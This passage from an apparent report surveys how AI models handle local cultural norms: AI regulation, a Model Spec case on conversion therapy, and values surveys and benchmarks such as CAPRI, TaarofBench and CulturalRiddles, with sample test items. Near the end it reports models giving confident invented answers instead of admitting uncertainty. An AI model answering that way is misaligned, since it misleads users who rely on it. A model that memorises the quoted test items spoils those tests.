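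These articles would do little for someone who asks a general chatbot about notice periods, because answering such questions doesn't normally make a system high-risk. They also regulate data, but a system with excellent data on Polish employment could still mistake a Polish user for a German one. The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

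China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans illegal content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. It also requires measures against discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and sex.

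Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act requires developers to study the place where people will use their system. China's measures specify which values a system must uphold, regardless of what its users believe. The EU also prescribes values, since the Act bans certain manipulative systems and some forms of social scoring, but it doesn't require chatbots to promote an official set of values in their answers.

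### One conflict, worked through

Suppose a country bans any material that presents same-sex relationships as acceptable, and most people there support the ban. A 20-year-old man tells ChatGPT that his parents want him to have "conversion therapy", which is supposed to make gay people straight, and asks whether it works. The Model Spec's sample answer on the subject says that major medical bodies have found that the practice lacks scientific validity and is linked to anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts.

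| What local people or the law might demand | Whether OpenAI's rules allow it |
|---|---|
| By custom, speak respectfully about the parents | Yes, because localization may change the tone |
| By majority opinion, say that the therapy works | No, because opinion cannot change the facts |
| By law, leave out the medical findings | Possibly, with a notice, unless they are safety-critical |
| By law, add a government claim that the therapy works | Unclear, even if the model labels the claim |
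| By law, report the man to the police | No, because a model may not act as an enforcer of the law or facilitate persecution |

The third demand depends on the meaning of "safety-critical", which OpenAI doesn't define in the Spec. If a link to suicidal thoughts counts as safety-critical, the model has to give him the findings despite the ban. If the term covers only immediate emergencies, he may get a notice that the law prevents ChatGPT from providing some medical information. He would know that something was missing, but not that it was a reason to refuse the therapy.

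The fourth demand puts two of OpenAI's rules in conflict. The Spec says the model must identify information added for legal reasons, which implies that some additions are acceptable. It also says the model must not undermine a user's ability to form an informed opinion, and a false medical claim undermines that ability even when it is labeled. The rule that applies to the fifth demand restrains only the model, so a court could still order OpenAI to hand over the conversation.

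Anthropic's honesty standard would stop Claude from saying that the therapy works. Claude would have to judge whether to withhold the findings, weighing the rule of law against the man's wellbeing and access to information. It should also consider what he is really asking, since he may already doubt the therapy and need help telling his parents no.

Better local data wouldn't solve this problem. If a developer trained a system on text that accurately reflected this country, most of that text would probably support the ban, and the man would get a worse answer.

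### How far to defer to local rules

One argument for deferring to local rules is that a foreign company has no authority to decide how another society should live. Residents of a democracy can vote out the people who made a law but not OpenAI's management. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a related reason why the Spec has models follow instructions from users and developers within set limits. OpenAI argues that if models instead chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

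Opponents can reply that this argument depends on who made the rule. It is much weaker where residents can't change their government, as in a monarchy whose subjects didn't choose its political line. OpenAI also bases its argument on respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom. A law that keeps medical findings from a patient reduces both, so the same reasoning can count against complying with it.

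A more practical argument for compliance is that if a company refuses, the government may block its service, and millions of people will lose help with homework and tax forms because of a few forbidden subjects. OpenAI gives "universal access to AI" as a reason for operating within local law. Opponents answer that each concession makes the next one harder to refuse, because removing a subject for one government shows all the others that it can be done. Defenders reply that users can see each removal, because the model has to announce it.

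Disclosure works best when a model leaves out something specific. For example, a notice can tell users that the law prevents the model from discussing a certain event. A political slant is much harder to label. According to eWeek, OpenAI would create the Emirati version by further training an existing model. If that training gave the model a political slant, it could affect which facts the model mentions first and which critics it calls extreme, across thousands of answers that each look complete.

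The main argument against deferring to local rules is that they can harm the people who most need advice. Dev and colleagues' warning about tests that reward adherence to dominant norms applies equally to laws, since both norms and laws can express a majority's dislike of a minority. Defenders of local rules reply that global rules also reflect a particular culture. A company may regard its own country's morality as neutral, and the dismissive answer about jirgas shows how easily that can happen. Leibo and colleagues prefer systems that communities customise themselves, partly to avoid this danger.

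That reply is strong for matters of custom. An outsider has little reason to object if a system follows local practice on how to address an elder or how bluntly to refuse an invitation, provided that users can ask for something else. The reply is much weaker for the man who asks about conversion therapy, because the medical findings are the same in every country and he can still make his own decision after hearing them. If a company must remove some content to stay in a country, a narrow omission that the model discloses is easier to defend than a hidden slant. Neither is acceptable if someone needs the missing fact to stay safe.

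Whichever side is right, the model's answer needs to account for the ban. An answer that ignores local law might advise the man to join a support group that meets in public, and attending could get him arrested.

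## Comparing models' answers with surveys of national values

Researchers often test whose values a model's answers resemble by giving it a questionnaire that people in many countries have already answered. They usually tell the model to reply with only a number. They then calculate the gap between its answers and a country's average as a measure of cultural alignment.

The gap between a model's answers and a country's survey results means different things depending on the prompt. If the prompt names no country, the answers show the model's default. If it tells the model to answer as a Jordanian, or to estimate what Jordanians would say, the gap shows how well the model can reproduce Jordanian values when given the context. Neither kind of prompt tests whether the model would detect that an ordinary request depends on context, or work out the country from cues.

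### A distance on a map of values

The best-known comparison, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), uses ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Respondents say, for instance, how happy they are, how important God is to them and whether abortion can be justified. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the same questions to place countries on a map. They reduced the ten answers to two scores using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of questions on which people differ most. The horizontal score runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The vertical score runs from traditional to secular values.

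The same calculation turns a model's ten answers into a point on the map. The gap is the length of a straight line between the model and the country:

distance = √[(x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²]

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with a wider range of models and placed OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.66 on the horizontal axis and 0.18 on the vertical. A country with an average of 1.26 and −1.62 would be 3 units away, since the differences are 2.40 and 1.80 and √(2.40² + 1.80²) = 3. A country at 6.06 and 1.98 would also be 3 units away, in the opposite direction. The distance alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is too secular or too traditional for a country.

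Tao and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, with survey responses from 107 countries and territories. All five models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They then tried cultural prompting, telling the model, for example, that it was an average human being born and living in Thailand. The results for GPT-4o varied widely.

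| Country or territory | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country in the prompt reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the national survey values by about a third. The answers moved closer to the survey values for 71% of the countries, but for the other 31 or so they stayed as far away or moved further. Finland was the closest country before the prompt named it, but not afterwards. Perhaps the model exaggerated whatever it associates with Finns, but the distances alone aren't enough to confirm that.

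The map's two scores capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so a model could share a country's exact position on the map and still answer several of the questions differently from people there. OpenAI has since replaced all five models, so the exact distances describe how its systems behaved up to 2024.

### How much the wording matters

Models' survey answers are less reliable than people's. A person who tells a pollster that God is very important to them will probably say the same to a slightly friendlier pollster. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models on surveys of national values and, according to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary, found problems with stability, extrapolating from some questions to others, and steering a model towards a chosen culture.

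In 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad measured the instability on the map by putting the ten questions to 12 models in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone, with ten wordings of each. Changing the tone alone moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.41 units. That is about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' study, and nearly three times the average improvement from cultural prompting. Another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, moved by only 0.11 units. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fairly steady overall, but its answer on whether homosexuality can be justified differed from the original in 25 of 29 rewordings.

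To judge whether such shifts matter, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question. They added the spread of answers when they repeated the same prompt to the spread when they reworded it, then divided the total by the spread between different models. If repetition produces a spread of 0.4, rewording produces 0.8, and the spread between models is 1.0, the ratio is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the difference between models and might hide it. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where they could calculate it.

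This result undermines claims that one model is more Scandinavian than another. The models could still share a lean, because the ratio compares them with each other and not with countries. Under the neutral tone, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map fell on the self-expression side, including four from Chinese developers. Falling on that side doesn't make a model Western, though, and the label poorly describes two of the Chinese models, which were so far towards the secular end that they fell off the researchers' chart.

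The other two models had no position because they refused to answer some questions. Llama3.1-8B would not rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, would not answer about national pride. Countries differ especially widely on such subjects, so refusals remove some of the most informative answers. Because of AceGPT-7B's refusal, this test cannot yet show whether training a model for Arabic speakers brought it closer to their values. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, which is a particular weakness when testing a model designed for Arabic.

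### Estimating other people's morals

A model with Western defaults could still accurately describe what people elsewhere believe. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026) tested this ability. In 2024, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire, then compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people.

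The questionnaire measures six values.

| Value | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Care | Compassion for others |
| Equality | Equal treatment |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match each person's contribution |
| Loyalty | Solidarity with one's group |
| Authority | Respect for leaders and traditions |
| Purity | Avoiding degradation and protecting what is sacred |

People rate statements from 1 to 5. In an article for the Argentine newspaper La Nación, the team gives two of the statements about purity. One compares the human body to a temple, and the other is about being upset by casual swearing. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, written for the psychology news site PsyPost, that the researchers asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers from the models. They also adjusted the human data to match each country's population by age and sex.

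The team combined a model's errors on the six values into one distance, as Tao and colleagues did with two scores. If a model's estimate for a country is 0.3 too high on care, 0.4 too low on purity and correct on the other four, the distance is √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5. The distance doesn't show which estimates were too high or too low, so the separate errors are still needed for that.

The models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. They also overestimated how strongly people in the United States, Canada and Australia hold moral values in general, and underestimated how strongly people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia do. According to Dolan, the distances between the models' answers and the survey results were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

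Suppose a user in Morocco asks how to deal with a colleague who keeps swearing in front of customers. A model that underestimates how much Moroccans value purity might treat the swearing as a minor matter of style and suggest ignoring it, even though the user's coworkers find it offensive. The study shows that models may start from a wrong estimate of local values even when told the country, but it doesn't show that they give such advice.

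Two follow-up tests make it less likely that the questionnaire or the use of English explains the models' errors. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and asked the models the same questions in those languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. A different questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, produced the same pattern. Dolan adds that the team ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMA and Google's Gemini Pro, so the problem may not be limited to OpenAI's models.

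The human data has weaknesses too. The main survey was online, and its respondents may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. If that makes them more like Westerners, the models' real errors could be larger than the study found. On the other hand, people in some countries may be more likely to tick "strongly agree", which would raise their scores on every value. That could explain part of the difference in overall moral concern, but it wouldn't easily explain why the models' scores were too high on care and too low on purity.

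The researchers acknowledge in La Nación that they don't know whether newer models make the same errors. They also haven't established the cause. They consider imbalanced training data a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose half of a country's people rate divorce at 1, never justifiable, and the other half rate it at 10, always justifiable. The average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 gets an excellent score for that country, even though nobody there gave that answer.

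Durmus and colleagues (2023) had tried to avoid part of this problem by comparing the full distribution of answers. If 60% of a population says yes and a model assigns yes a probability of 90%, this method records a gap even though yes is the most common answer in both. They found that models' default opinions were closer to those of people in some countries than in others. But a distribution for a whole country doesn't show which people agree with each other across many questions, and Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear what to do when people within a country disagree.

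Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used a method from anthropology called cultural consensus theory. The method measures how closely each person's answers agree with everyone else's, and estimates how far the group shares a single pattern of answers. It gives more weight to people who follow the pattern closely when calculating the group's consensus. They applied the method to World Values Survey data from ten countries, then to answers from ten models, each given six prompts that steered it towards the country in question. They grouped the countries by ethnic diversity.

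In the five more diverse countries, which include Malaysia, Peru and the United States, the models' consensus matched the human consensus on 80% of questions about corruption but only 36% of those about science and technology. On both topics, the models agreed with each other more than people did.

The opposite happened with questions about happiness in the five less diverse countries, which include Japan and Greece. People there shared a pattern of answers that the models did not reproduce.

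Some of the excess agreement is unsurprising, because a model asked to speak for Peru has good reason to give the typical Peruvian answer each time. Sixty such answers will vary less than those of a real sample. This is a serious defect if a researcher uses models in place of survey respondents. For a person seeking advice, the danger is that the model presents the majority's view as the country's view without mentioning that many people disagree.

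### Writing in the local language

A user who writes in Korean probably has some connection with Korea, so one might expect a model's answers in Korean to be closer to Korean values. Researchers have tested whether they are, and whether using Korean brings the answers closer to those values than naming the country does.

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asked ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective, and collected 332,640 answers. Changing the language altered the answers, but naming a cultural perspective brought them closer to the values of the relevant population than changing the language did. Doing both was no better than naming the perspective in English. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States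 and Japan. Because Japan is among these countries, the result is another reason to be careful about calling the models' values "Western".

The models may not have been good enough at some of the languages. If so, a model with better Danish should give answers closer to those of Danes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, looked for this relationship in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They found it in Google's Gemma models, but it was inconsistent in OpenAI's models and in the OLMo family from the research institute AI2.

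A model might become fluent in a language without learning local values for several reasons. It can learn correct Portuguese from texts such as washing-machine manuals, which contain no information about Brazilians' views on divorce. Some text in a language is translated from another, some languages have little text online, and people in different countries often share a language. Rystrøm and colleagues' comparison shows that language skill is an unreliable guide to alignment with local values, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

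Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, used only the language of the questions to represent each country. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether 13 actions, including divorce, bribery and political violence, can ever be justified, on a scale from 1 to 10. They used the original survey wording in each language and asked every question ten times. For countries surveyed in several languages, they weighted the model's answers by each language's share of the questionnaires. The method gives Argentina, Chile and Mexico identical answers because everyone surveyed there used Spanish.

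The model's answers varied between languages, but they matched the surveys best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On subjects such as abortion, divorce and casual sex, the model's answers differed much less between countries than the survey answers did, and they clustered around Western levels of acceptance. Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than people in non-Western countries, so there is better support for the reduced variation between countries than for a bias in either direction.

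Western bias alone doesn't explain the model's answers on other subjects. The model condemned tax cheating, fare dodging and bribery almost everywhere, and more severely than most populations did, including Western ones. People in nearly every country gave political violence low ratings, but the model's answers varied considerably between languages. Users in Western countries can also get answers that don't reflect local opinion.

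### From survey answers to advice

In the April 2026 preprint *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager. These requests are closer to ordinary use than survey questions, since few people ask a chatbot to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. The prompts covered ten countries, some in English and some in the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India".

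Two other AI models scored the 840 replies on a scale from 1 (advice that puts the group first) to 5 (advice that puts the individual first). Jeripity Venkata then converted a related World Values Survey question to the same scale and subtracted the country's average from the score for the advice. If advice to an Indian user about a woman's career after marriage scores 3.9 and the survey average is 2.08, the gap is +1.82.

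On average, the advice was more individualist than the survey figures, with a gap of +0.76. Advice about marriage and women's careers was the most individualist, while advice about challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than the survey figures. The average gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and negative only for Japan (−0.43). Jeripity Venkata attributes Japan's result to outdated stereotypes of the Japanese as group-minded. But Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries. A model that gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice would produce a large positive gap for Nigeria and a negative one for Japan, even without stereotypes of either country.

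The sizes of these gaps are not very reliable. One independent researcher did the study, and the two AI judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575. Subtracting a survey average from a judge's score also assumes that a 3.9 represents the same amount of individualism on both scales, which nobody has shown. More fundamentally, the audit may have used the wrong survey question for divorce. Jeripity Venkata used question 45 to measure attitudes to divorce, but Vicario and colleagues list divorce as question 185. If question 45 is the wrong one, the gaps for the two marriage dilemmas mean very little.

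The audit's comparisons between prompts are more useful because they don't depend on the survey. In all three models, stating the user's country shifted the advice towards the group more than switching to the local language did. When the country was already in the prompt, using the local language made Claude's advice slightly more group-minded and Gemini's slightly more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's. This supports Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's finding that a stated country is a stronger cue than language, and extends it to newer models and more realistic requests. It doesn't show whether naming the country also improves a model's behaviour when it has to act on a norm.

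The studies have different weaknesses. Tao and colleagues used only ten questions in English, Zewail and colleagues relied on people who answer surveys online, and Vicario and colleagues tested a single small model. A flaw in one design is therefore unlikely to explain why all of them found a poorer match for people outside a fairly small group of rich countries. That finding holds despite the objections about wording, as does the evidence that naming a country usually helps more than changing the language. But those objections do undermine claims about a model's exact position on the map and rankings of models by small differences in distance.

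Even a perfect match with a survey wouldn't show that a model gives good advice. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict how it behaves in everyday conversations.

With Jordan named in the prompt, GPT-4o's answers came within 0.36 units of the Jordanian average, one of the method's best results. But if a woman in Amman had decided to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes, and GPT-4o answered her as the average Jordanian would, it might tell her to stay when she wanted help explaining her decision to them.

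## Controlled tests of whether models act on local norms

Researchers test whether models act on local norms by giving them tasks where the right answer depends on a local convention, such as reporting a temperature, suggesting a gift or replying to a taxi driver. Survey scores don't show how models handle such tasks. The researchers change one part of the prompt at a time, such as a hint about the user's country, the country's name or the language of the request. If the answer changes too, the change in the prompt is the likely cause.

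### Knowing the country but using the wrong unit

Units of measurement are convenient to test because most countries have a standard one, which leaves little room for dispute about the right answer. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built a set of 4,992 conversations called CAPRI, with users from ten countries including Brazil, France, Iran, Japan and the United States. In each one, the user talks to a chatbot and then asks about a picture, for example "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" The researchers removed pictures with visible text, so the model has to choose the unit itself. In the 3,672 conversations where the question is about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, they scored the unit and ignored the number.

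The test used six levels of cue about where the user is from. At the lowest level, the user asks the question with no conversation before it. At the second, a conversation comes first, but with every local detail removed. The next three levels contain implicit cues. The conversation stops after one cue, such as a purchase from the French shop Fnac, stops after a second, such as a phone number in the French format, or continues to its natural end. At the highest level, the user says "I am from France".

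Miao and colleagues describe how a model should arrive at its answer with a formula:

P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)

X is the conversation so far, y is a possible answer, and B is a possible background for the user, which in practice means a country. P(B | X) is the probability that the user is from that country, given the conversation. P(y | X, B) is the probability that the model would give answer y to someone from that country. The sum covers all possible countries.

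Suppose the thermometer reads 40 °C (104 °F) and the user mentions buying it from Fnac, a French retailer. The model assigns an 80% probability to the user being French and 20% to the user being American. It would always tell a French user "40 °C" and an American "104 °F", so the probability that it answers "40 °C" is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. If a French phone number then raises the probability that the user is French to 0.99, the probability of "40 °C" rises to 0.99 as well. In a model that follows the formula, a better guess about the user's country leads directly to a better choice of unit.

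Miao and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several versions of the openly available Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. When asked directly where the user came from, the models were almost never right without cues, right about 80% of the time after one cue, and nearly perfect after two. They chose the correct unit 30–60% of the time without cues, and improved much more slowly as cues were added. A model could therefore identify a user as French and still answer in Fahrenheit. Stating the country outright narrowed the gap between identifying the country and choosing the right unit for every model except Llama.

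The scores for units were poor given how well a simple baseline would do. Most of the ten countries use metric units, so a program that always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations. The prompt told the models to suit the answer to the user's background. People don't usually add that instruction, so the models might do worse in ordinary use.

The gap closed for the best models when the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering. They then chose the right unit at least as often as they had named the right country. They could do slightly better on units because a model that mistakes a Korean user for a Japanese one will still get Celsius right. Letting the models reason without the instruction helped less. Even with the instruction, the smaller Qwen and Gemma models still had a clear gap, so prompting alone may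 not be enough for the small models that run on phones and other cheap hardware.

The conversations without cues also show what the models assume by default. Many models declined to guess the user's country. Those that did guess most often chose the United States, and one version of Qwen did so 94% of the time. Yet the models mostly answered in metric units and gave prices in US dollars, a combination that none of the ten countries uses. A model's default can therefore be American for one question and European for the next, rather than a single country that a developer could identify and correct.

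Miao and colleagues checked whether the cues were fair by asking people who had lived in each country to play the chatbot. These participants chose the right unit in 91% of conversations with users from that country, but in only 75% of the American conversations mixed in as a control. People make mistakes on this task too, although many of these participants had left the country they were answering for and were living in the US or the UK.

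The remaining 1,320 conversations concern words with no official definition, such as "afternoon" and "evening", either of which could describe 6 p.m. The models' answers differed more between countries as cues accumulated, but the changes were small. Stating the country changed between 2.6% and 8.6% of answers, depending on the model, compared with a conversation without local details. The researchers had no correct answers to compare the models' answers with, so it is unclear whether the changes brought them closer to local usage.

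### What naming the country adds

A country's etiquette is less settled than its units of measurement, and a model may not know it. To test whether models don't know a custom or know it but fail to apply it, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, wrote 9,261 scenarios about customs in 75 countries and varied how much they told the model. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. The researchers may also tell the model that the party is in Indonesia, that people don't open gifts immediately, or both. They count putting the present aside and opening it later as the correct answer.

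The study tested three fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. Each model answered once by choosing between two options and once in its own words.

| What the prompt contained | Correct when choosing between two options | Correct in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| The situation only | 70–78% | 40–52% |
| The country | 76–87% | 58–75% |
| The norm | 86–98% | 76–82% |
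| The country and the norm | 93–98% | 93–96% |
| The country and a false norm | 29–44% | 16–43% |

The scores for choosing between two options overstate the models' ability, because guessing alone gives 50% and a model only has to recognise the right behaviour. A user who asks what to do with a present doesn't supply two options. The choice format also understates the benefit of context. Naming the country improved the answers models wrote themselves by 14.5 to 22.8 percentage points, but improved their choices by only 5.7 to 11.4.

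Naming the country helped even when the prompt already stated the norm. Almost all of this benefit came from norms that differed from what the model would have advised by default. Outside the English-speaking countries, the models followed such norms 61–67% of the time when the prompt didn't name the country, and 88–92% when it did. Without a reason to expect different customs, a model may treat an instruction to leave a present wrapped as a mistake.

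When no country was named, the models' answers fitted Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US better than the other 70 countries, by 21.8 to 26.3 points. Naming the country where the scene took place reduced this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. So most of the disadvantage for users elsewhere came from what the models assumed by default, which a user can correct by adding three words. The rest is harder to remove, because it remained even when the country was named.

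To find the source of the default, Arif and colleagues also measured how much a model's internal activity changed when they added a country's name to the prompt. The change was smallest for the United States in all three models, which suggests that the models were already processing a request that named no country much as they would an American one.

### When the prompt contains a false norm

Across all the scenarios, the models answered less accurately when the prompt included a false local norm than when it included no cultural information. For example, when the prompt wrongly said that Indonesians open gifts immediately, the models usually accepted the claim.

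The researchers tested whether the models lacked information about the right custom. They took cases that Llama and Gemma had answered correctly from the country's name alone and added a false norm to the prompt. Llama still answered 25.5% of them correctly, and Gemma 17.6%. The researchers then blocked the part of the computation that carries the false norm into the answer. Accuracy rose to 88.9% for Llama and 85.7% for Gemma, so the models had retained the correct information, but the false norm had overridden it.

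How often the models accepted a false norm depended heavily on how it was presented. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, only 5–7.5% of answers were correct. When the user added that they doubted the claim, the figure was 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. This is a practical problem for chatbots that search the web, because they may treat a mistaken travel guide as a reliable source. Users who doubt a claim can reduce this risk by saying so.

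Further training on correct answers about each country's customs improved the models' accuracy when the prompt gave only the country, but made them even more likely to accept a false norm. Training that included false norms, with answers that corrected them, raised accuracy on prompts with false norms to 85–93%, even for countries that the researchers had left out of the training. It also lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points when the norm in the prompt was true.

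Training a model to resist false norms could disadvantage people who know their own community well. A norm counts as "false" here if it contradicts the Cultural Atlas, a published guide that describes customs country by country. If a user says that everyone in her Jakarta family opens presents immediately and asks how to thank an aunt for hers, the model might correct her about her own family. Arif and colleagues recognise this danger. Their scenarios contain only general claims about a country, so they don't test whether a model would distinguish such a claim from a description of one household.

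### Refusing a free taxi ride

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean and refuse things they may want. At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver might say, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian passenger would normally recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying, while a passenger who took it literally would thank the driver and get out.

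Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, used the taxi ride as one of 450 scenarios in a test called TaarofBench. Each scenario specifies the place, the two people's roles, some background, the first speaker's words and the kind of reply that custom requires. In the taxi scenario, the model plays the passenger. "That's very kind, thank you so much!" fails, although it is friendly and interprets the driver's words correctly. "No, I couldn't possibly. Please, let me pay" passes.

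Taarof would be out of place in 30% of the scenarios, so a model can't pass by refusing every offer. For instance, if an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, refusing could seem disrespectful. The researchers gave 30 of the scenarios to 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers and 11 non-Iranians. Heritage speakers typically learn a language at home in a country where most people speak another.

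| Who answered | Correct when custom requires taarof | Correct when taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five AI models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The scores for scenarios that require taarof are much more informative than the scores for those that don't. Someone who has never heard of the custom will accept the drink at the meeting anyway, which is why the non-Iranians did well when taarof wasn't required. When it was required, the models did about as well as the non-Iranians or somewhat worse. Even the native speakers departed from the expected answer about a fifth of the time, so a perfect score would not mean perfect agreement with Iranians.

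Writing the scenarios in Persian raised GPT-4o's score by 33 points and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 by 32, to 68.6%. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English version made little difference to the larger models. In the surveys, by contrast, naming a country usually helped more than changing the language. The difference may be because taarof consists largely of set phrases. A model trained on many Persian conversations may have learned the usual reply to the driver's offer without connecting it to the same offer in English. Persian speakers would then get better help than a tourist who asks in English what the driver meant.

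Polite replies often failed to follow the custom. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. Human raters unfamiliar with Iran could just as easily mistake general politeness for following the custom.

A reply can also pass for the wrong reason. In one scenario, a woman offers to pay for dinner and custom requires her friend to insist on paying instead. GPT-4o insisted, but explained that the man customarily covers the meal. Nothing in the scenario indicated that the friend was a man, and the custom applies to both sexes. GPT-4o gave the expected reply 43.6% of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man, so gender stereotypes may account for some of its correct answers.

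Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach taarof to Llama 3, which had given the expected reply in 29 of the 78 test scenarios that required it (37%). Its score rose to 58% with 12 examples in the prompt and to 59% with further training on good replies. It rose most, to 79% (62 of 78), with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies so that it learns to prefer the better one. After that training, the model also did slightly better where taarof was out of place, improving from 17 to 19 of 27 scenarios, so it hadn't merely learned to refuse everything.

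The result is impressive for a training set of only 532 examples, but it doesn't show that the model matched native speakers. The native speakers answered a different selection of scenarios, and GPT-4 both wrote some of the training replies and judged the final answers. Each scenario also ends after one reply, whereas real taarof can continue through several rounds of offer and refusal, and someone who never stops refusing has also misread the custom.

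### The German 9/11

The taxi scenario requires a model to know and apply one convention, while a riddle can require it to choose between two readings of the same cue. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a project led by volunteers and the research group Cohere Labs, contains 6,191 original riddles from 167 native speakers and covers 45 countries and 51 languages. In one German riddle, the model must give the "name of the German 9/11".

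To an American, 9/11 means September 11. Germans write the day before the month, so in a German riddle it can mean November 9. On that date the German republic began in 1918, the Nazis organised attacks on Jews across the country in 1938, and the Berlin Wall opened in 1989. Germans call it the *Schicksalstag*, or day of fate. To solve the riddle, a model has to read "9/11" in German date order instead of taking its most famous meaning, then recall the name *Schicksalstag*.

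Some models named the attacks of September 11, 2001, even though every prompt named the country and the text was in German. One model worked out that the date was November 9 but gave the date instead of its name. Another answered with the Reichstag fire of 1933, which is part of German history but unrelated to the date.

The researchers tested 28 model configurations, including some models more than once with different settings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, 79.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 76.3%. But no model exceeded 22% on riddles in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. The median score on riddles in American English was 73%.

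Language skill explains only part of this difference. Translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English raised five models' accuracy from 22% to 32%, but the same models scored about 69% on communities whose languages are common on the web. Accuracy can also differ widely between communities that share a language. On average, the models solved 46.3% of the riddles from Chinese speakers in Singapore and 28.5% of those from mainland China.

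Some of these differences may come from the authors. Most communities had only one or two, and one author's riddles may be much harder than another's. The authors set out to write tricky questions, and nearly half of those who answered a survey had tried their riddles on an AI system. A riddle could qualify even if many people in the community couldn't solve it. A low score for Mongondow therefore doesn't mean a model would fail to answer simple questions about life there.

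The models' failure to say when they didn't know an answer is easier to interpret, because it doesn't depend on comparing communities. The prompt told them to answer "I don't know" in that case, but they did so in only 0.8% of the responses that people or simple rules had scored, and no model did so more than 3.81% of the time. Overall, they gave about 70 wrong answers for every "I don't know". The most common kind of error was an answer that was invented or unrelated to the riddle.

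This overconfidence may do more harm than the low accuracy to someone asking about an unfamiliar place. A traveller who gets a confident wrong answer has no reason to ask a local person, as they might after hearing "I don't know". This matters most in places the model usually gets wrong. A model that almost never reports doubt is also unlikely to ask the user for missing context.

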